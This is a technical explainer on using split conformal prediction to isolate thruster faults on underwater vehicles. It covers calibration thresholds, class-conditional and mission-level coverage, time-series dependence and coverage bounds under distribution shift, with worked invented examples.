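# Conformal prediction for underwater fault isolation when deployment differs from calibration

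## Fault isolation, prediction sets and the calibration threshold

Fault isolation means identifying which part of a machine is faulty. On an underwater vehicle, that part may be a thruster (an electric motor with a propeller), and a neural network trained on the vehicle's sensor readings can identify which thruster is at fault. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers, designed to contain the right one at a rate the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. Engineers need labelled examples to set the method up, and the rate holds only if later cases resemble those examples. If the examples come from a test tank, cases at sea may not resemble them.

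### Detection and isolation

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its usual condition, and a failure as a permanent interruption of the system's ability to do its work. For example, a propeller with fishing line round its shaft has a fault, while a burnt-out motor has failed. The book *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* divides diagnosis into detection (establishing that there is a fault and when it began), isolation (finding its class and location) and identification (determining its type, size and cause). A classifier whose labels pair a thruster with a severity does isolation and part of identification in one step, and "isolation" here refers to both.

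Detection is a yes-or-no question, while isolation is a choice among many labels, so engineers sometimes build them as separate programs. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) used simulated data for a rocket engine's electrically driven valves and built a binary classifier for detection and a separate multiclass classifier for diagnosis.

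Suppose a vehicle with six thrusters begins to veer to port while the pilot commands a straight course. The gap between the commanded and actual headings is enough to detect a fault but not to choose a remedy, because a weak thruster on one side and a thruster stuck at full power on the other can produce much the same turn. If the software identifies the faulty thruster, it can switch it off and share its work among the other five. A wrong identification can be worse than none, because if thruster 3 is at fault and the software switches off thruster 4, the vehicle has four sound thrusters left and the faulty one is still running.

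A classifier of this kind usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs z₁, …, z_K (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest softmax value can be a poor estimate of the chance that the top label is right. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A trained network's top softmax value was 1.0 for one image, which it labelled correctly, and 0.998 for another, whose true class it ranked 27th. Softmax values may be more reliable for thruster data than for photographs, but the softmax formula doesn't ensure this.

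Even if the probabilities are trustworthy, an operator who sees a top label with probability 0.46 also needs to know whether the second most likely label is the same thruster with milder damage or a different thruster. And a rule such as "switch off above 0.9" has no known error rate until somebody checks it against labelled cases. Split conformal prediction is one way to do this check.

### The split conformal procedure

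Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the recipe for any classifier that outputs a number per label:

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data, then leave it alone.
2. Hold out n other labelled cases, which played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
3. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the true label fits the input. The simplest choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), one minus the softmax value of the true label y.
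4. Choose a miscoverage level α, the rate at which the set may miss the true label. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The half-brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new reading, score every candidate label and keep those at or below the threshold. The prediction set is C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

The resulting coverage, the share of cases whose set contains the true label, is at least 1 − α on average, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable (their joint distribution is the same in every order). This holds however inaccurate the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would be random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. A poor classifier therefore produces large sets, and good coverage alone does not show that a diagnosis is useful.

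The "plus one" in step 4 accounts for the new case. With 20 calibration scores and α = 0.1, taking 90% of the scores would set the threshold at the 18th smallest, whereas the rule sets it at the 19th, since ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = 19. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that when no two scores are equal, coverage is exactly the threshold's rank divided by n + 1. Coverage would therefore be 18/21, or about 86%, with the 18th score, and 19/21, or just over 90%, with the 19th.

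A very small calibration set may not give a finite threshold. At 90% coverage with eight scores, the rule calls for the ninth smallest, which does not exist. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) add an infinite value to the list of scores, so that every label enters the prediction set in this case. A finite threshold requires at least nine labelled cases at 90% coverage and at least 99 at 99%. Ninety-nine cases is a lot to collect for thruster faults, which somebody has to produce on purpose and label.

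Angelopoulos and Bates write that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman. The original version, now called full conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set and refits the model for every candidate label of every new case, which seems impractical for a deep network on a vehicle's computer. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit the split form, which trains the model only once, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and co-authors.

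### Nineteen scores and one new reading

The following numbers are invented. Engineers ashore run a vehicle with deliberately weakened thrusters, hold out 19 labelled readings, and score each as one minus the softmax value of its true label. In order, the scores are:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.23, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.57, 0.72, 0.94

With α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.72. A label enters the prediction set if its score is at most 0.72, which means its softmax value is at least 0.28. Because the scores are all different, coverage averages exactly 18/20, or 90%, over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Any one batch of nineteen calibration scores may give somewhat higher or lower coverage.

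Now a new reading arrives. To keep the arithmetic short, let the classifier choose among only five faults.

| Candidate fault | Softmax value | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster 3, complete loss | 0.46 | 0.54 | yes |
| Thruster 4, complete loss | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |
| Thruster 3, partial loss | 0.14 | 0.86 | no |
| Thruster 4, partial loss | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |
| Thruster 6, partial loss | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

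The number of labels in a prediction set matters less than whether they require different actions. A system that acted on the top label would switch off thruster 3, but the prediction set also contains thruster 4, so the sensible next step is to test which one is faulty, for example with a short pulse on each. If the set had instead contained complete and partial loss of thruster 3, the operator could have switched that thruster off without first finding out how severe the loss was.

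Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, give sets of this kind to railway maintenance crews. Their classifier sorts early anomalies in track circuits, the electrical equipment that locates trains, into ten failure types. On signals recorded almost entirely in a laboratory, the sets averaged 1.06 labels at 99% target coverage. Mukherjee and colleagues interpret a single label as high confidence, and two as a short list that still helps a crew plan its work.

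That interpretation is reasonable, but it is easy to trust a single label too much. The 90% in the example is an average over all readings, so single-label sets are not necessarily right 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues give an extreme illustration in which a model has memorised nine tenths of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Sets that cover every memorised case and miss all the others have 90% coverage, but they fail on the cases where they are needed.

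If the classifier gave all five faults a probability of 0.20, each would score 0.80, above the threshold, and the prediction set would be empty. An operator could make the serious mistake of reading this as "no fault". An empty set means only that no label fits as well as the true label did in most of the calibration cases. It is not good evidence of a fault outside the training data either, because very accurate classifiers routinely produce empty sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, report an average of 0.91 labels per set for a network that was right on 94.6% of images in the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, so some sets must have been empty. The target coverage was 90%, lower than the network's accuracy, which made the threshold strict enough to reject some top labels.

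### A second way to score a label

Scoring each label by one minus its softmax value gives the smallest average set when the softmax values match the true probabilities, but it applies one cut-off to every reading. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, argue that easy inputs, where one label has nearly all the probability, and hard inputs, where the probability is spread across labels, need different treatment. Under a single cut-off, the misses are concentrated on the hard inputs. If partial losses of thrust are harder to tell apart than complete ones, coverage could be 90% overall but much lower on partial losses.

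Their alternative is an adaptive score. Sort the labels from most to least probable and add up the softmax values until the label in question is included. In the table the running totals are 0.46, 0.77, 0.91, 0.97 and 1.00. Romano and colleagues also draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each reading and subtract that fraction of the label's own softmax value:

s(x, y) = p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ₖ₎ − u · p₍ₖ₎, where y is the k-th most probable label.

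With u = 0.5, the five faults score 0.23, 0.615, 0.84, 0.94 and 0.985. These scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so the 19 calibration cases must be rescored to find a new threshold. If that threshold is 0.93, the set contains three labels: both losses of thruster 3 and complete loss of thruster 4. The reading with 0.20 for each fault, which had an empty set before, now has scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so its set contains all five labels. This is far better for an operator, who gets a long list of possible faults instead of an empty set when the classifier's probabilities don't favour any fault.

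Without the random number u, a calibration case whose true label has a softmax value of 0.99 scores 0.99, so the easiest cases push the threshold up and the sets grow. With it, an easy reading can produce an empty set by chance. For example, a top label at 0.99 scores above the threshold of 0.93 whenever u falls below about 0.06. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by always adding the label at which the running total reaches the threshold, which makes the sets somewhat larger. The algorithm printed in Romano and colleagues' paper takes the "largest" value at the given rank, but the logic of the method and the other descriptions of it require the smallest.

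Romano and colleagues compared the two scores on simulated data with ten labels, measuring coverage in the slice of inputs where it was lowest. Even with the true probabilities, the simple score fell well short of 90% in that slice, while the adaptive score reached it. On real images, the adaptive score's gain is smaller and requires larger prediction sets. Dabah and Tirer tested both scores on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using a network called ResNet152 and a 90% target. Sets averaged 1.95 labels with the simple score and 6.34 with the adaptive score. Among the 5% of classes furthest from the target, coverage was off by 23.1 percentage points with the simple score and 16.0 with the adaptive one.

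ImageNet has a thousand classes and a thruster classifier has perhaps a dozen, so the prediction set sizes will not carry over, but the direction of the trade-off probably will. When there are few possible labels and a follow-up test is easy to run, the adaptive score seems the safer default, though none of these comparisons used thruster data.

### Calibrated probabilities are something else

The word "calibration" has another meaning in machine learning. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Basora and colleagues explain that, of all the cases where the classifier gives a class a score of 0.8, 80% should belong to that class. The usual fix for a deep network is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit held-out labelled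 data. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities. Scaling doesn't change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

Conformal calibration sets a threshold on the classifier's probabilities without changing them. The table's 0.46 for thruster 3 stays the same whether or not thruster 3 is at fault in 46% of such readings. A team can use either procedure alone or combine them, but the order matters when it combines them. Suppose engineers fix the threshold at 0.72 and then apply T = 2 to the classifier. The top two probabilities fall from 0.46 and 0.31 to about 0.33 and 0.27. Thruster 4's score rises to 0.73, which is above the threshold, so thruster 4 drops out of the set although nothing about the vehicle has changed. The threshold applies only to the version of the classifier it was set for, so any later adjustment to the classifier requires a new threshold.

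When Dabah and Tirer set the temperature and then the threshold, which is the right order, overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target for every network and score they tried. With a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling increased the average size of the adaptive sets from 5.31 labels to 9.14, while sets from the simple score barely changed, from 1.62 to 1.57. Dabah and Tirer call it surprising that better probabilities made the adaptive sets larger. Scaling did reduce the adaptive score's coverage error in the worst-served classes, from 12.6 points to 9.0.

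Akhavan Attar and colleagues note that temperature scaling improves the probabilities on data like the training data, but unfamiliar inputs can still produce confident softmax values.

### A threshold set ashore

Zhou and colleagues state that split conformal prediction requires calibration cases from the target population, the one in which the classifier will be used. They study an old model used in new conditions and assume that a small batch of newly labelled cases from those conditions is available. If the method is calibrated on that batch, the coverage guarantee holds however out of date the model is.

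An underwater vehicle rarely starts a mission with that batch. Labelled thruster faults come from a simulator, a tank or a sheltered harbour, because people can weaken a thruster on purpose there and know which fault they caused. Engineers compute the threshold from these faults before the mission and store it on board. None of the five steps changes the example's threshold of 0.72 once the vehicle is in the water. Suppose the true fault scores above 0.72 in three readings out of ten during the mission, compared with one in ten during calibration. The sets will then miss the true fault 30% of the time, even though the operator's screen still shows "90%".

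## Why the coverage guarantee needs exchangeable data

The proof of the guarantee relies on counting positions in a sorted list. In the example with 19 calibration readings, suppose the operators later learn which fault caused the new reading and score it like the others, giving 20 scores. The prediction set contained the true fault if the new score was at most 0.72, the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it was among the lowest 18 of the 20. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, the chance of this is 18/20, or 90%.

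### The rank argument

We assume that the n calibration scores and the new score s are all different, and we set the threshold's rank to k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉.

1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when s is at or below the threshold q.
2. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when s is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.
3. The n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so s is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1.
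4. The chance that s has rank k or lower is therefore k/(n+1).
5. Rounding up adds less than one to (1−α)(n+1), so coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Only step 3 uses exchangeability. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, explain this step using an unordered bag of all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, then given the bag's contents, each is equally likely to be the new one. But if true faults score higher at sea than in the tank, the new reading from the sea is more likely to be one of the high scores in the bag. Step 3 is then false, and no other step corrects for this.

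Ties can only raise coverage, because every label that scores exactly q enters the set. The lower limit therefore still holds when scores tie, but the upper limit may not. If a broken classifier gave every label the same probability on every reading, all scores would be equal, every set would contain every label, and coverage would be 100%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, notes that breaking ties at random removes the problem.

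None of the five steps uses the classifier's accuracy, so the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier. But engineers must finalize the scoring rule before they use the calibration cases. A network trained on those cases would probably give their true labels unusually low scores, so the new case's score would tend to rank above theirs. The proof in Marques reorders the calibration and future cases but not the training cases, so it allows any amount of fitting to the training data but none to the calibration data.

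Exchangeable readings need not be independent. If all 20 readings come from one motor-current sensor that reads too high by an unknown amount, the shared error makes them dependent. Every ordering of them is still equally likely, so the guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail if somebody replaces the sensor after the 19th reading.

### What one calibration set delivers

The probability in step 4 is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new readings, but a team at sea has only one calibration set. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the team can calculate exactly how likely the coverage of its threshold is to differ from 90% by any given amount. Each calibration score has a percentile, the share of all possible readings that score lower. These percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the classifier, and a threshold's coverage equals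 its percentile. Coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution with mean k/(n+1) and variance k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)). Marques proves that coverage over an unlimited run of future readings has the same distribution even when the data are exchangeable but not independent.

For a 90% target, the formula gives these spreads:

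| Calibration cases | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |

One team in twenty that calibrates on 19 readings will get a threshold with coverage below about 77%, even if it makes no mistakes and conditions at sea match those in the tank exactly. According to Marques's table, a team needs 128 cases to be 95% sure that coverage is within five points of a 90% target, and 3,448 to be as sure that it is within one point.

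Measured coverage also varies by chance on short missions. With 100 calibration cases and 50 later readings, the share of sets that contain the true label has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a crew that measures 84% can't conclude from this alone that the calibration has failed.

A team that wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can use a higher rank. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) do this in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* when they calibrate safety margins for teams of robots. They choose an acceptable probability δ of getting too low a threshold, then take the smallest rank r for which a binomial count with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at most r − 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, so the prediction sets get larger.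 With the same α and δ, the smallest workable calibration set grows from nine cases to 29. The method also requires the scores to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

Coverage averaged over time can be even more misleading. A method could reach 90% in the long run by listing every fault nine times out of ten and no fault the tenth time, which would give an operator no useful information. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) study thresholds that change as data arrive, and argue for judging them by their coverage given the data already seen.

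### Coverage within each class

The 90% is also an average over different kinds of reading. A monitor that runs for a whole mission needs a "no fault" label, which will be the true label for most readings. Suppose 95% of readings are fault-free, and the calibration set has the same mix, with 950 fault-free readings and 50 faulty ones. If the classifier mistakes every fault for normal running, the true labels of the faulty readings have the highest scores, at ranks 951 to 1,000. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, which belongs to a fault-free reading. Coverage is then about 95% on fault-free readings and zero on faulty ones, which averages out at 90%. The guarantee holds, but the prediction sets for faulty readings contain "no fault" and omit the actual fault.

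The ideal would be 90% coverage for every possible input, which Zhou and colleagues call feature-conditional coverage. They note that finite data generally can't provide it without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets. A practical compromise is to ask for the target coverage within groups chosen beforehand. For fault isolation, the obvious groups are the faults themselves. Class-conditional coverage (label-conditional coverage in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues) means

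P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

To get coverage for each fault label, engineers group the calibration cases by true label. For each label y, they set a threshold q_y equal to the ⌈(1−α)(n_y+1)⌉-th smallest score among the n_y cases with that label. Label y enters the prediction set if its score is at most q_y. In the earlier table of five faults, partial loss of thruster 3 stayed out of the set because its score of 0.86 exceeded the common threshold of 0.72. If the calibration cases with that fault had produced a threshold of 0.90, the label would have entered the set.

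The proof applies the same rank argument to one class at a time. It requires only that a new reading with a given fault be exchangeable with the calibration readings that have the same fault. The class proportions don't matter, so engineers can calibrate on a tank dataset in which half the readings show a fault and use the thresholds on a vehicle that rarely fails, provided each fault produces readings with the same distribution in both places.

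Calibrating each class separately requires more data, because the minimum of nine cases for 90% coverage, or 99 for 99%, applies to every class. A vehicle with six thrusters, two fault severities per thruster and a "no fault" label has 13 classes, so it needs at least 117 calibration cases for 90% coverage and 1,287 for 99%. If a class has fewer cases than the minimum, every prediction set includes its label.

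Nine calibration cases per class is the bare minimum for 90% coverage. The threshold is then the largest of the nine scores, and coverage for that class follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, so about 13% of such calibration sets give coverage below 80%. Per-class coverage is also an average over conditions within the class. Coverage of "thruster 3, partial loss" could therefore be well below 90% in strong currents if most of the calibration readings come from still water.

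Even so, class-conditional calibration seems clearly the right choice for a monitor whose readings are mostly nominal. Overall coverage gives the operator almost no information about coverage on faults, which are the reason for having the monitor.

### Readings from the same mission

So far a "case" has been a single reading, but a vehicle may record several readings a second. Two readings a second apart share a speed, water current, battery charge and usually a fault, so they are far from independent. Their order also matters because neighbouring readings resemble each other more than distant ones do, so the readings are not exchangeable even if the vehicle and the water don't change in the long run.

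A common way to handle data from several missions is to pool the readings, shuffle them and split them at random into calibration and test sets. This makes the two sets exchangeable with each other, so measured coverage will be near the target. But every test reading then has close neighbours from its own mission in the calibration set, which a reading from a new mission would lack. Shuffling does not make readings from a new mission exchangeable with those from earlier ones.

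Suppose one mission in ten takes place in a strong current, where true faults always score higher than in calm water. A team collects 100 readings from each of ten missions and calibrates on all 1,000. This gives the team only ten draws of the current, and the probability that none of them is strong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, the threshold covers about 90% of calm-water readings and no strong-current readings, so coverage over future missions is about 81%. If the 1,000 readings were independent, the Beta distribution would put 81% coverage more than nine standard deviations below the mean.

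Split conformal prediction still often works well on time series, and good theory now explains why. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) considers a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. It measures dependence with the β-mixing coefficient β(τ), which is close to zero if the readings before a gap of length τ are nearly independent of those after it. If β(τ) falls towards zero as the gap grows, the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction drops below its target by at most a small amount.

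In simulations by Oliveira and colleagues with a 90% target, coverage fell well below the target only when dependence was extreme. One series followed the rule W_t = λW_{t−1} + noise, where a λ near 1 means that values change slowly. Coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99, then fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. At one reading per second, correlation at those three values of λ would halve in about one minute, 12 minutes and two hours. Water turbulence and wave motion probably change on a timescale near the first of these, while a draining battery or a turning tide is closer to the last. They also tested minute-by-minute financial prices, where coverage over a year was slightly below 90%. The experiments involved predicting numbers instead of fault labels, and none used data from a vehicle.

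Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, give a sharper account. Take a series of n calibration readings and one new reading, delete a block of τ consecutive readings, and swap the two pieces that remain. With exchangeable data the swap would change nothing. Their "switch coefficient" measures how much it does change the joint distribution, averaged over the places where one could cut. Since the swap can bring any reading into last place, a small coefficient means that the new score is almost equally likely to hold any rank, which is step 3 of the proof in approximate form. Deleting τ scores moves the threshold only slightly, and for a stationary series the loss of coverage is at most

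τ/(n+1) + 2β(τ), for whichever τ makes the sum smallest.

If the vehicle records one reading per second and readings more than 60 seconds apart are independent, Barber and Pananjady's bound limits the loss of coverage to 6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration readings and 0.6 points with 10,000. The earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues shrinks more slowly, with the square root of τ/n, where τ is the 60-reading gap and n is the number of calibration readings. Barber and Pananjady also prove that for some time series the loss is at least (1−α)/4 times their own bound, where 1−α is the target coverage, so nobody can improve that bound by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

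Many fault classifiers take a window of recent readings as input, and overlapping windows make neighbouring scores dependent even if the raw readings are exchangeable. If the classifier uses L earlier readings, the bound becomes (τ+L)/(n−L+1) + 2β(τ). With L = 50, the example's maximum loss rises to about 12 points for 1,000 readings and 1.1 points for 10,000. A further penalty applies if the calibration readings directly follow the training readings in the same recording, since the classifier may fit the first few calibration readings unusually well. Taking the training and calibration readings from separate missions avoids this.

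These results support calibrating a threshold early in a mission and using it later in the same mission, if conditions stay steady. They give much less support for carrying a threshold from old missions to a new one. In the invented example, the strong current lasts for the whole mission, so no gap within the mission is long enough for its influence to fade. For series whose behaviour changes, Oliveira and colleagues sketch a version of their bound that adds a penalty for the difference between the distributions of the new reading and the calibration readings.

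### Calibrating by mission

If missions are exchangeable but the readings within them are not, the mission can serve as the unit of calibration. Cherenson and Panagou do this for their robot teams. They score each robot by its worst error over the mission, then reduce the scores of all robots of one type to a single number. For example, if four out of five robots must stay within their limits, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five. Errors within a mission can depend on each other in any way. The sample size for calibration is the number of missions, regardless of how many robot scores each mission produces.

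A thruster monitor could use the same idea in two ways. Engineers could pick one reading at random from each mission, which gives the target coverage for a random reading from a new mission. Or they could use the true fault's highest score from each mission. Prediction sets would then contain the true fault at every moment in 90% of missions. The table compares these options for an invented campaign of 20 missions with 600 readings each.

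| | All readings pooled | One random reading per mission | Highest score per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration scores | 12,000 | 20 | 20 |
| What must be exchangeable | Readings | Missions | Missions |
| What the 90% refers to | Single readings like those in the pool | A random reading from a new mission | Whole missions without a miss |
| Minimum for a finite threshold | 9 readings | 9 missions | 9 missions |

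The highest score in a long mission may be close to 1, in which case the prediction sets would contain nearly every label. One compromise, based on Cherenson and Panagou's allowance for one failing robot, is to use each mission's 95th percentile score and accept a miss on 5% of its readings. Pooling all the readings still makes sense with many missions, because the pool then includes most of the conditions that will occur in a new one. With ten or twenty missions, I would trust the mission-level figure more, even though its uncertainty is wide.

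Mission-level calibration can also use a separate threshold for each class. If every mission has only one fault, finite thresholds for 13 classes at 90% coverage require 117 missions. If the crew instead runs through all 13 conditions in every mission, each mission supplies one score per class, and nine missions are enough. At 99% coverage, the crew would need 99 such missions.

Applying the threshold can make missions stop being exchangeable. Cherenson and Panagou point out that a new safety margin changes how the robots move, and therefore the errors in later missions, so they add an allowance for the largest change the new margin could cause. A thruster monitor has the same problem if its prediction sets determine when to switch a thruster off, because the vehicle then moves differently than it did during calibration. Counting by mission doesn't fix this, and it doesn't make a mission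 in a tank exchangeable with one at sea.

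## How far coverage can fall after a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the calibration data and the one a vehicle encounters in deployment. After a shift, the 90% coverage guarantee no longer applies, but there is still a limit on how far coverage can fall, which depends on how much the shift changes the distribution of the true label's nonconformity score.

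### A bound for a fixed threshold

Suppose engineers computed the threshold q ashore, and the new reading is independent of the calibration readings. Let F(t) be the share of true-label scores at or below t in calibration conditions, and G(t) the same share in deployment.

1. In calibration conditions the threshold's coverage is F(q), which averages at least 1 − α over possible calibration sets.
2. In deployment its coverage is G(q), so the shift costs F(q) − G(q).
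3. This cost is no greater than the largest gap between F and G at any value of t, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
4. That gap is no greater than the total variation distance d_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, because "the score is at most t" is one such event.

Coverage in deployment averages at least 1 − α − d_TV, where d_TV is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves a tighter bound, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in place of d_TV, for split conformal prediction with independent, continuous scores.

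Suppose the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores built from logits can do this because they can take any value, unlike scores of one minus a softmax value, which lie between 0 and 1. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses a logit-based score, the highest logit among the other labels minus the label's own logit. With a large calibration set, the 90% threshold for standard normal scores is 1.28.

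If every true-label score rises by one standard deviation at sea, coverage falls to 61%, the share of a standard normal distribution below 0.28. The total variation distance between the two bell curves is 0.38, so the bound guarantees only 52%. The table repeats the calculation for other shifts. Its last column comes from a more general theorem, explained below.

| Rise in true-label scores | Actual coverage | Total variation distance | Lower limit, fixed-threshold bound | Lower limit, general theorem |
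|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 85% | 0.10 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.20 | 70% | 54% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.38 | 52% | 28% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.68 | 22% | 0.1% |

The bound is loose for a shift of one standard deviation because the gap between the two curves is largest at a score of 0.5, below the threshold. With a 69% coverage target, the threshold would be 0.5 and coverage would fall to 31%, the full drop the bound allows. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) describes a similar Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound as tight in the sense that, with enough calibration data, it is reached at some miscoverage level.

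A stricter target doesn't protect against the shift. At a 99% target, the threshold is 2.33, and the same rise of one standard deviation reduces coverage to 91%. Misses become nine times as common as planned, compared with about four times at the 90% target.

These bounds are more useful for understanding a failure than for predicting one. Estimating the distance requires true-label scores from deployment, and a team with those scores could measure coverage directly. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical value of such corrections for conformal prediction debatable. A team can instead assume a limit on the distance and raise the threshold to allow for it, but it would have to justify that limit.

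### The general theorem and its weights

The fixed-threshold bound assumes that the new reading is independent of the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that needs no assumption about the joint distribution of the readings. The bound also lets engineers give more weight to the calibration readings they trust most.

Each calibration reading i gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new reading gets weight 1. Dividing by the total gives normalized weights w̃_i = w_i / (w₁ + … + w_n + 1). The threshold is the smallest score for which the normalized weights of all calibration scores at or below it sum to at least 1 − α. The new reading's normalized weight is assigned to an infinite score, as in the unweighted method, so the set includes every label if the normalized calibration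 weights sum to less than 1 − α. Setting every weight to 1 gives the unweighted threshold.

Write S for the list of n calibration scores followed by the new reading's true-label score, and Sⁱ for the same list with the new score and the i-th calibration score swapped. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i · d_TV(S, Sⁱ).

The proof has three steps:

1. Call a position in a list "high" if its score exceeds the weighted (1 − α) quantile of all n + 1 scores. In any list, the high positions have a total weight of at most α.
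2. If the prediction set misses the true label, then position i is high in the swapped list Sⁱ, where it holds the new score. This step needs every w_i to be at most 1, so that no calibration reading outweighs the new one.
3. Swapping changes the probability that position i is high by at most d_TV(S, Sⁱ). Averaging over positions with the normalized weights gives a miss rate of at most α plus the weighted sum of distances.

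If the data are exchangeable, swapping leaves their distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights. If the scores are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th calibration score and the new one. For d = 0.38 this bound is 0.62, which gives the 28% in the table. The general theorem gives the weaker of the two bounds here because it must also hold for dependent readings.

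Giving recent readings more weight can help when conditions drift. Suppose a team has 1,000 independent labelled readings in time order, and each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance from the new reading. With equal weights, the theorem limits the loss of coverage to 10 percentage points. If the weights shrink by a factor of 0.99 with each step back, the limit is 2 points. Barber and colleagues tested these shrinking weights on half-hourly records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

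Fixed weights help much less when every calibration reading comes from the same tank, because all the readings then differ from sea readings by the same amount and there are no better ones to favour. Reducing all the weights together lowers the bound on lost coverage, but by no more than about a tenth if the threshold is to stay finite, because a 90% target then requires calibration weights that add up to at least nine. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss, because every prediction set then contains every label.

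### What a higher threshold cannot restore

In the normal example, raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.28 brings coverage back to 90% but makes the prediction sets larger. How much larger depends on the scores of the wrong labels. Suppose these are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, both before and after the shift. Each wrong label then enters the set 4.3% of the time at the old threshold and 24% of the time at the new one. For a classifier with 13 labels, 12 of them wrong for any reading, the average prediction set grows from 1.4 labels to 3.7.

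The worst case is a shift that makes the true label indistinguishable from the others. The prediction sets are then effectively random selections of labels, and must contain an average of 11.7 of the 13 labels to reach 90% coverage. Changing the threshold can restore coverage but not the classifier's ability to tell faults apart.

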